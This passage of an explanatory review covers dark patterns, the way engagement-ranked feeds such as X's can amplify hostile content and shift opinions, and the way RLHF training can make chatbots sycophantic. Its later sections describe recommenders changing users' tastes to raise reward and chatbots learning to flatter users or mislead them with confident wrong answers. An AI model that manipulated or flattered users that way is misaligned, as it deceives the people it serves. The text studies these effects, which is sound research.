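# Deceptive design and manipulation by recommendation algorithms and generative AI

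## What counts as deceptive design and manipulation

Deceptive design, which many researchers call "dark patterns", is interface or conversational design that steers people into choices that benefit the provider but go against the people's own intentions or interests. Most early research dealt with shopping sites and privacy settings, where a person had designed the button or written the misleading text. Software now makes many of these design decisions. Recommender systems select and order the content in video and social media feeds by predicting how each user will respond. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, write chatbot replies and some of the web pages where people shop.

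A clock on a clothing shop's web page counts down to the end of a sale, but the sale price stays the same after the clock reaches zero. A cook in a video feed praises a frying pan and links to a shop that pays her a commission, but nothing on the screen marks the video as advertising. Someone asks a chatbot whether an airline must refund a cancelled flight, and it gives a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one.

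Misleading countdown clocks and undisclosed commissions, like the cook's on the frying pan, are common. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur et al., 2021) reports that over 40% of the countdown timers in an earlier survey of shopping sites either restarted when they reached zero or had no effect on the offer. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) cites a finding that most commission-paying promotion on platforms such as YouTube and Pinterest is undisclosed. The cases differ in who misled the user. Someone at the shop ordered the clock, while the cook didn't disclose her commission and a recommender system showed the viewer her video. No one at the chatbot company wrote the chatbot's wrong answer.

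### Definitions of deceptive design

The user-experience designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for designs that trick people into doing what they would not otherwise have done. In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) distinguished these designs, which are made with care and a solid knowledge of psychology, from ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness and mistakes. The website he started that year described dark patterns as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying or signing up for something.

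The site has since moved from darkpatterns.org to deceptive.design, and other researchers have also replaced "dark" with "deceptive". *Theorizing Deception* (2024) gives two reasons for the change: "dark" links badness with a word that people use for skin colour, and "deceptive" is more accurate. The second reason is doubtful, because many of these designs don't deceive anyone.

Mathur and colleagues ran into that difficulty when they compared 19 definitions from research papers, legislation and official reports. Eight of the definitions leave out the designer, and another eight require intent by the designer. More than half mention neither a benefit to the service nor a harm to users. Some clash with their authors' own examples. Confirmshaming, for instance, means wording a refusal so that it shames the user ("No thanks, I like paying full price"). It is on Brignull's list of tricks, yet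 it hides nothing. Nagging, where an app repeatedly interrupts with the same request, also hides nothing. Mathur and colleagues conclude that the field has a family of related concerns rather than a single concept. The designs all change either the options in front of the user or the information the user relies on to choose.

Mathur and colleagues' list of harms to the individual is probably more useful in practice than any of the 19 definitions. People lose money when a free trial turns into a subscription they did not know they had started. They lose privacy when refusing cookies is harder than accepting them, as on HuffPost, where a cookie notice offered "OK" on its first screen but put refusal behind a sequence of seven screens. They also lose time and attention, as when the grocery service Instacart kept beeping its delivery workers' phones until they accepted lower-paying jobs. Mathur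 and colleagues admit that judging harm requires a baseline that is hard to establish. It is often unclear what the user would have chosen on a neutral page, because all marketing shapes what people want to some degree, and wants are unstable and hard to measure.

*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists of dark patterns into an ontology, or shared hierarchy of terms. It gathers 262 named patterns from academic, practitioner and regulatory sources and merges those that describe the same thing, leaving 65. Of these, 35 are specific patterns that an observer could detect on a screen, 25 are broader approaches, and five are general strategies.

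| Strategy | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others on the screen | A large coloured "Accept" button beside a pale "Reject" link |
| Forced action | Demands an extra step, or prolongs use, as the price of a function | A site that makes shoppers open an account before they can pay |
| Social engineering | Plays on cognitive biases and the wish to follow others | A false notice that only two items remain |
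| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would change the user's mind | A shop that slips an extra item into the basket |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | A membership that takes a minute to start online and a phone call to cancel |

Not every pattern sits comfortably in its box. Gray and colleagues file auto-play, where the next video starts by itself, under forced action, although the viewer can always press stop. More important for what follows is how they define the whole class. A dark pattern, for them, is a design choice that subverts, impairs or distorts a user's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "regardless of the designer's intent". Brignull's careful trickster has dropped out of the definition. (European law has categories of its own, onto which Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services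 Act*, have mapped 59 known patterns.)

### How recommender systems and language models work

When someone opens an app, a recommender system typically gathers candidates, perhaps a few thousand videos out of many millions. For each candidate, a statistical model estimates the chance that the user will click, reply or keep watching, based on what this user and similar users did before. A formula combines these estimates into a single score, and the videos with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The system records how the user responds, and engineers retrain the model on these records. The system can do all this without measuring whether a video is true or whether the user will be glad to have seen it. Such measures affect the ranking only if the company adds them to the formula. Many companies score mainly by engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies, watch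 time and return visits.

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats. Its makers first adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well how a huge body of existing text continues. That text includes novels, sales copy and quarrels, so the model also learns manipulative language. To make a chatbot, the makers then collect people's ratings of sample replies, train another program to predict those ratings, and adjust the model so that its replies score higher. People may give high ratings to incorrect replies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions that wrong answers may sound assured because authoritative wording persuaded raters.

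### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion gives people open reasons and lets them judge those reasons for themselves, while manipulation bypasses or exploits their judgment, often covertly. Deception, in the usual philosophical sense, means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, and Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also use true statements, as when someone tries to keep a friend from flying by talking about real recent crashes. Coercion leaves the victim's judgment intact but removes every acceptable option except one.

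These distinctions come from thinking about people. To apply them to software, Carroll and colleagues group the elements of earlier definitions under incentives, intent, covertness and harm. None of the four is a clear-cut test by itself.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, which is the number that training is meant to increase, such as a count of clicks. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a causal diagram of a feed. At each step x, the system observes the user's state, shows posts and receives a reward r_x. The posts also alter the user's later states, which affect later rewards. If the system maximises only r_x, altering the user's future tastes doesn't increase its reward, though showing a lurid headline to win a click still may. If it maximises the sum of r_x and later rewards, it can also raise that sum by choosing posts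 that change the user's later state.

Suppose football fans click more predictably than people with mixed tastes. A recommendation algorithm could then get more clicks by turning a user into a football fan. Researchers call this a preference shift, meaning that the recommendations changed what the user wants.

Platforms have considered long-term rewards partly as a way to reduce clickbait, but these rewards can also encourage manipulation. Short-term rewards don't reliably prevent it, since engineers who keep whichever retrained version earns the most can push a system towards the same long-run strategies. A system with an incentive to manipulate may still never learn how if it has too little data, and a language model can manipulate without being rewarded for it, simply by imitating its training text.

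Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it likely that manipulation requires it. On their account, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she does not. Deceptive design does not always fit this division. A user who sees a refusal button worded to shame her knows what it is trying to do and does not assent, but she can still click "no", so she has not been coerced in the sense of being left with only one option. Philosophers such as Allen Wood and Robert Noggle, whom Mathur and colleagues cite on this point, hold that manipulation can be overt, which seems right at least for interfaces.

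Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an influence, but the question itself encourages them to say yes. Even a system's engineers may not know what it is doing.

Harm depends on what the outcome is compared with, although it looks like the plainest of the four. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it. For a feed, that means estimating how the same user would have fared without it. The alternative could be random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and each gives a different answer. Comparing users with their earlier selves is worse, because people change even without the feed, and change is often for the better, as when a news feed corrects a reader's false belief.

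Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation instead of deciding which kinds qualify. Under that definition, a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more would be manipulative, because its only purpose is to influence them.

### Why intent is hard to assign

With the shop's clock, an email or a design brief might show what the people behind it intended. Intent is already less clear when a company chooses its pages by A/B testing, which means showing different versions to different groups of visitors and keeping the version that does best. *A primer on design industry terminology*, a chapter on Brignull's website, describes how large companies use such tests to find out what makes people click, buy or agree to legal terms. According to the chapter, the same methods can help or harm users, depending on what the business owner intends.

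But suppose a team tests forty checkout pages to see which brings in the most revenue, and the winner is one on which customers overlook a pre-ticked insurance box. Perhaps nobody looked into why that page won. This team doesn't fit Brignull's contrast between the careless designer and the careful trickster, because it ran the test carefully but didn't plan the trick.

People play almost no part in choosing what a recommender system or language model shows a user, since no one inspects each feed or reply beforehand. That leaves the software as the remaining candidate for intent. Carroll and colleagues say they attribute no mind to it. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as working out how its behaviour serves some objective, and they go through several attempts to make this definition exact.

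One of these is inspired by criminal law and sets four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result.

A feed easily meets some of these conditions, since it could have shown other posts and it gains when the user stays. It is harder to tell whether it foresees anything. Foresight would require a model of cause and effect inside the system, and in many systems any such model is spread across millions of numbers that no one can yet read reliably. The system's internal categories may also differ from human ones, so a process that ends in changing someone's mind may not look like a plan to do so.

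Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, makes a similar point from media studies. Outsiders can rarely trace a platform feature to a designer's particular decision, and algorithmic systems mix human agency with non-human agency, to which the concept of intention hardly applies.

Gray and colleagues drop intent from the definition, which solves the practical problem of recognising a pattern. But a system that is trying out actions at random may mislead someone once by accident, and it seems wrong to class that with a regular practice. A reasonable substitute for intent is whether the behaviour recurs and whether the company keeps it after learning what it does. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that a human manipulator need only pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. The checkout team fits that description fairly well.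 This standard also keeps responsibility with the people who run the system, where Carroll and colleagues say it belongs.

### Banal deception

The definitions so far treat deception as a departure from how a medium ought to work, a view that the media scholar Simone Natale thinks leaves out most deception. In *Deceitful Media*, Natale (2021) introduced the term "banal deception" for deception that is part of how a medium ordinarily works, so that users no longer notice it as deception. Cinema shows still pictures in quick succession, and viewers see movement. A telephone or Zoom call gives a sense of closeness to someone far away. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa speak in humanlike voices, and people fall into the manners they would use with a person.

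Natale lists five features of banal deception. It is ordinary, it is somewhat useful to users, and they don't question it. It leaves gaps for the imagination to fill, as a voice without a body does. Developers design it using what they know about human perception.

Users take an active part in the deception. People wish Alexa goodnight while knowing that it does not sleep, and users of the companion chatbot Replika can grow strongly attached to what they know is software. Natale sees no use in asking whether such people "really" believe in the machine, because people can believe and disbelieve at the same time.

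One example from generative AI, taken from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, is ChatGPT's word-by-word display of its replies. It looks like someone typing and encourages users to treat the program as a person. A language model does generate text piece by piece, so the misleading impression comes from the program's normal operation.

Natale also claims that platform algorithms and AI are spreading banal deception by automating communication. The makers of cinema and sound recording had to study human senses and build what they learned into a fixed product. Digital platforms, by contrast, automatically collect knowledge about their users and adapt to each of them, and language models reproduce the patterns of human conversation. This account of the mechanism is convincing, but Natale supports the claim about its spread with examples and does not measure how much banal deception there was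 before or is now.

One objection is that "banal deception" is too broad a concept, since it covers films, phone calls and phishing-like data collection. Natale answers that deception forms a spectrum, with fraud at one end, and that whether it is acceptable depends on the outcome. A companion chatbot that awakens affection may be harmless, but not if the company uses that affection to influence its users' politics. This answer is sensible, but it implies that "banal deception" describes a mechanism, and that a design is not wrong just because it uses it.

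*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) defines a dark pattern as the absence of a function that products of the same kind normally have, when that absence both harms the user and benefits the designer or owner. For example, people expect to be able to cancel a subscription, and a company that provides no way to do so keeps charging them.

Cinema and the telephone are not deceptive under this test, because their users paid for an illusion and got it. A software fault that misleads customers but earns the company nothing is a defect the company should repair, not deceptive design. "Loss" has to include time, personal data and the choice a person would otherwise have made, or the test would exclude most of what Mathur and colleagues describe.

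Many cases are mixed. The "like" button gives people pleasure but also makes it harder for them to leave, and the balance surely differs between users. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want, for instance how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and having the recommender take the answer into account. Researchers could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Both methods define users' loss by their own wishes, but a platform has little reason to respect an answer that reduces its revenue, and people whose tastes the feed has changed may well approve of the change.

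## How ranking feeds by engagement can favour manipulative content

A company can fill a feed with hostile or misleading posts without meaning to. If its software ranks posts higher when they get more replies and viewing time, and hostile or misleading posts get more of both than others, they will appear near the top. Researchers have good evidence that ranking by engagement can promote angry political posts in this way. The evidence that this ranking changes what people think is weaker and more mixed.

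### From candidates to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It released code for its default feed, "For You", in January 2026 and again in August. The August release is 10 to 15 times larger and includes the ranking weights, according to Global Dating Insights' *X opens more of its ranking algorithm code to the public*.

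When someone opens X's feed, one component gathers posts from accounts they follow, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts from accounts they don't. Both sets go to a model called Phoenix, which predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with each post, according to the overview X provides with the code. Heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that Phoenix's inputs include the user's past likes, replies, profile visits and time spent, as well as blocks and mutes.

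The software then combines the predictions for each post into a single score:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, such as a like, and each w is the weight the company gives that response. A weight can be negative, so a likely block or complaint pushes a post down. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, and the software logs each user's responses for the next round of training.

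An invented example shows how much a post's ranking depends on the weights. Post A is a neighbour's photograph of her tomatoes, and post B claims that everyone in the reader's town is lazy.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tomatoes) | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.11 |
| B (insult) | 4% | 5% | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 | 0.09 |

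When likes and replies have equal weight, the post about tomatoes ranks first, but the insulting post overtakes it once a reply counts for more than one and a half likes. The engineer who set the reply weight at 10 may have hoped for more conversation and never seen either post.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the August release of X's own code, reports that a predicted like counts for 0.5 and each second of predicted viewing time for 0.004. On paper, 125 seconds of viewing therefore add as much as a certain like. The analysis warns against treating this as a real exchange rate, partly because the code makes five further adjustments after the sum. Social Media Today took an earlier set of weights from X's documentation: 10 points for opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Those weights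 gave a large advantage to authors who argued with their readers.

The order of the posts also affects what goes into the logs. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked which posts they would like to read more about. The same ten posts appeared in different positions for different people. A post in sixth place or lower had about 40% lower odds of being picked than the same post at the top, although participants rarely gave position as a reason. Position did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged the post to be. Unless engineers correct for this, a model trained on such logs will count the effect of its own ranking as part of a post's appeal.

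Outsiders can't use published code to predict which posts a feed will favour. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of code that Twitter released in 2023, two models trained on the same data with different algorithms behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. The weights in the code show how much the company values a reply, but whether insults or harmless posts get the replies depends on the users.

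### What people click and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by what they do, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences. It treats a reply as a sign that the user wants more posts like that one, even though people also reply to posts that annoy them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who each installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets from the user's engagement-ranked feed, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions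 about all of these tweets, shown in random order.

The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings usually vary). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep people coming back. Readers did feel somewhat happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

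When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the ranked ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the platform, but this evidently did not mean that they valued the political tweets it showed them.

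This is better evidence of exploitation than earlier studies offered. Those studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but perhaps people had simply chosen to follow emotional accounts. Similarly, later work on YouTube found that many viewers reached extremist channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had suspected that recommendations led them there. Milli and colleagues compared the ranking with what people would have seen from the accounts they had chosen, and then asked them about each tweet. However, their study covers only one moment on one platform, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is unlike scrolling past them.

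An obvious remedy is to add readers' stated preferences to the score. Suppose the company in the invented example also predicts how likely the reader is to say they want more posts of this kind, and estimates 60% for the tomato post and 20% for the insult. If this prediction has a weight of 1, the tomato post scores 0.80 and the insult 0.74, so the tomato post now ranks above the insult.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by stated preference alone. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan. It was also more one-sided, because most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely avoided the problem. A platform would have far more than twenty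 tweets to choose from, so its results could be better or worse.

A Stanford-led team gave 715 X users a standard questionnaire covering 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people set the weight of each value and re-sorted their X feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

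Stated preferences may not be users' true preferences. People may describe the preferences they would like to have, and the wording of a question affects the answer. On most platforms, users also rarely answer questions about their preferences, while the software records their clicks continuously.

### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

People tend to notice the time and decide whether to go on when they reach a stopping point, such as the last page of a newspaper or the closing credits of a television programme. Infinite scroll removes these stopping points by loading more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user decides to stop. Notifications, such as a message that someone has replied, give people who have already stopped a reason to open the app, where they see the feed again.

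These features also supply the ranker with data. Each extra post shown produces another record of how the user responded, even if they only paused for three seconds. A longer session provides more data for predicting what will keep that person's attention, and better predictions can lengthen the next session. A company can rank notifications in the same way, by predicting which one will bring the user back.

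Some of this data means very little. If a video autoplays while the viewer is making tea, the app may log two minutes of watching that nobody chose. A formula that rewards every second of viewing will score those minutes much as if the viewer had been paying attention. Autoplay can therefore inflate the measure by which the company judges its feed.

Whether these features amount to deceptive design depends on the context. Someone listening to music while cooking wants the next song to start. The case against autoplay is stronger when the off switch is hard to find or autoplay turns itself back on, and stronger still when people keep saying that they meant to stop earlier. The features are also part of the EU's cases against TikTok and Meta. Their effect is hard to measure separately because platforms normally run them together with the ranking. The field experiments described below changed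 which posts people saw but not how the feed scrolled, so they can't show how much the lack of stopping points matters.

### How long-term rewards can favour changing people's tastes

A ranker rewarded for engagement over months can increase it by changing users' tastes, for instance by turning people into football fans, as well as by catering to the tastes they already have. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). At the time, YouTube, Meta and others were experimenting with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which bring the most reward in the long run.

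A taste may be easier to satisfy because more videos match it, or because people who hold it strongly click more. In the model Carroll and colleagues use, a list of numbers u describes how much the user likes each kind of content, and another list x describes an item. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives the engagement with that item, written u·x.

Suppose a user rates football and cooking at 0.5 each, so a video of either kind scores 0.5 for engagement. If a month of mostly football changes the ratings to 0.9 and 0.1, every later football video scores 0.9, and the extra 0.4 per video adds up over a year. The algorithm may even get more engagement in total by starting with videos that do poorly, if they change the user's ratings in a way that raises later scores.

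Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes changed according to a rule from earlier economic research. The ranker with long-term rewards pushed almost all of them towards the same tastes. A ranker that maximised immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect. Under random recommendations, the users' tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

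The proposed remedy avoids having to say which tastes are good. The designer names some changes as "safe shifts" and penalises the ranker for straying far from them. The crudest version allows no change from where the user began. A better one uses "natural" shifts, which Carroll and colleagues approximate by how tastes would develop under random recommendations. They measure the distance like this:

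distance = sum over time of the expected value of (x·u − x·u_safe)

Here x is the item the user chose, u is the user's taste under the ranker, and u_safe is the taste the user would have had under the safe shift. If the football fan would still have rated football at 0.5 after a month of random videos, each football video adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to the distance. Tastes can't be observed, so the researchers estimate them by training a model on records of what people were offered and what they picked, then using it to simulate tastes under the ranker they are considering. In the simulation, the long-term ranker scored 35% worse on this measure than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a ranker with the penalty. The penalised ranker still produced engagement.

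A recommendation system can shift people's preferences without any planning. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, by a step proportional to the strength of the feeling. They prove that a system can then do very well by repeatedly recommending one mildly liked item. If a person's liking for the item starts at 0.2 on a scale up to 1, and the step size is 0.1, their formula gives a liking of 0.81 after twenty showings and 0.99 after forty. The result follows from the assumption, and they acknowledge that people also get bored, which would have the opposite effect.

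Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to using natural shifts as the standard because people also have preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so a feed that slowly made mushrooms appealing would help him. A penalty for every departure from the random feed would discourage that change. Ashton and Franklin propose that the system ask users which changes they welcome, though they concede that a recommender might then try to change those wishes instead. The objection seems right, but Carroll and colleagues present their list of safe shifts as a cautious one, which means some harmless changes will be flagged, and a designer could add welcome changes to it.

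The more serious weakness is that all of this evidence comes from simulations and proofs, in which the researchers wrote the rule by which tastes change. These results show what a ranker could gain if people's tastes did change that way. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

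Field experiments on real feeds have mostly measured political attitudes. These differ somewhat from the tastes modelled in the simulations, but measuring them still shows whether a change in ranking changes the people who use the feed. A common measure is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, each rated from 0 to 100.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Showing fewer of these posts near the top for ten days reduced affective polarization by about 2.1 points. Because the rest of the feed stayed in place, the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the kind of post that engagement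 ranking favours. Ten days is a short period, and the effect might fade.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election campaign. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternative rankings on all three sites for up to six months.

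| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives depart from type | No clear effect |
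| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | No clear effect |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankers, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 points, as people felt warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. That change is small, but it would undo roughly two and a half years of growth in American polarization, which has risen by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The three rankers without a clear effect also leaned towards less polarization. The "bridging" ranker seemed to work better when it also downranked toxic posts, but the difference between the two versions was too small to distinguish from chance.

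The effect on business was mixed. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, so a ranking that produces less hostility need not reduce the time people spend on a platform, at least on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that people may dislike negative news or miss posts from accounts they follow.

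Of the ten planned outcomes, only polarization, time spent and user experience changed, with no change in empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a change by the platforms might have a larger effect. The sample leaned Democratic (62%), and only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although those who dropped out did not differ noticeably from those who stayed.

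Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, assigned at random. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the ranking on and switching it off.

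Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's political opinions to the right. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, by 0.11 standard deviations on the researchers' index, and their views on the war in Ukraine moved towards the Kremlin's by 0.12. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Party allegiance and affective polarization did not change. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the effects small but pointed out that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used ranked feeds for years.

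Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred participants. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists.

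The researchers tested X's feed as a whole, so engagement scoring may not have caused the rightward shift. They note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, by then Elon Musk. But an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners, so Musk can't be the whole explanation.

Not every change of opinion is the result of manipulation. An activist who argues openly for a policy is persuading people. The ranking's role is harder to classify, because it determined which activists people came across and users couldn't see what it had left out. If manipulation has to be covert, as one account holds, the ranking comes closer to it than the posts do.

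### Why the Facebook and Instagram studies found no effect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change (Guess and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people less from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarization.

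The second half of the X experiment is consistent with this. When Gauthier and colleagues moved people from the ranked feed to the chronological one, their political opinions did not change. Their explanation is that a ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts still appear in the chronological feed after ranking is switched off. Among people who had switched ranking on, even the chronological feed came to contain 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts. Facebook's users had been using ranked feeds for years by 2020, so switching ranking off then may not have revealed its earlier effects. The explanation also fits a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarized, since leaving also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

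It is plausible but not proven. X users who had already chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than other users, and followed the news more. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control, that might make some people react more strongly to a change of feed.

The studies also tested different changes to the feed. A chronological feed still shows hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, because it isn't designed to reduce hostility. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, and the most effective rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved such posts down or added news. The studies measured different outcomes as well. Gauthier and colleagues, like the Meta researchers, found no change in affective polarization. The opinions that did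 change on X were about events then in the news, and such opinions are probably easier to shift than feelings about a party. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each tweet, and momentary irritation may have no detectable effect three months later.

An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves everyone else's unchanged. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate what would happen if everyone switched from a ranked feed to a chronological one. They modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, treating what people see separately from whether they retweet it. After the switch in the model, people spread their retweets over more accounts, the audiences of different camps overlapped more,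 and engagement fell modestly. An experiment that measures individual attitudes could miss such a change in who listens to whom.

The simulation reproduced the real separation between audiences only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61), and it measured retweets, not beliefs. It also assumed that ranking doesn't change what people post. On a real platform, politicians and journalists notice what gets attention and write more of it, so ranking can also change the chronological feed that researchers use for comparison. None of these field experiments could measure that effect, which may be larger than the effects they found.

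## How training chatbots on user approval teaches them to flatter and mislead

Unlike a recommender system, which chooses among existing posts, a chatbot writes its own replies. Training on user feedback changes how it writes so that its replies earn higher ratings. When people rate a pleasing reply above a correct one, this training can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

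### From ratings to a changed model

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI outlines how it trains ChatGPT. The model learns first from text, then from examples of good replies, and then through reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, the training software scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward, combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

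To get a reward from people's opinions, developers usually show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a program to give each reply a number, r, so that the differences between the numbers match the raters' choices. In the most widely used version:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a developer trains a model on such a reward. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The training favours high rewards but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case the result is:

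new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward.

Suppose a tenant pastes his lease into a chatbot and wrongly says it lets him leave without notice. Reply A praises him for reading it so carefully. Reply B points to the clause that requires two months' notice. Raters who only skim the lease pick A 60% of the time, which makes A's reward 0.41 higher than B's. If the model wrote A 30% of the time before training, weak optimization for reward (β = 1) raises that to 39%, and strong optimization (β = 5) raises it to 76%. If raters had picked A only 40% of the time, strong optimization would have cut it to 5%. Training can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into a larger majority in the model's replies.

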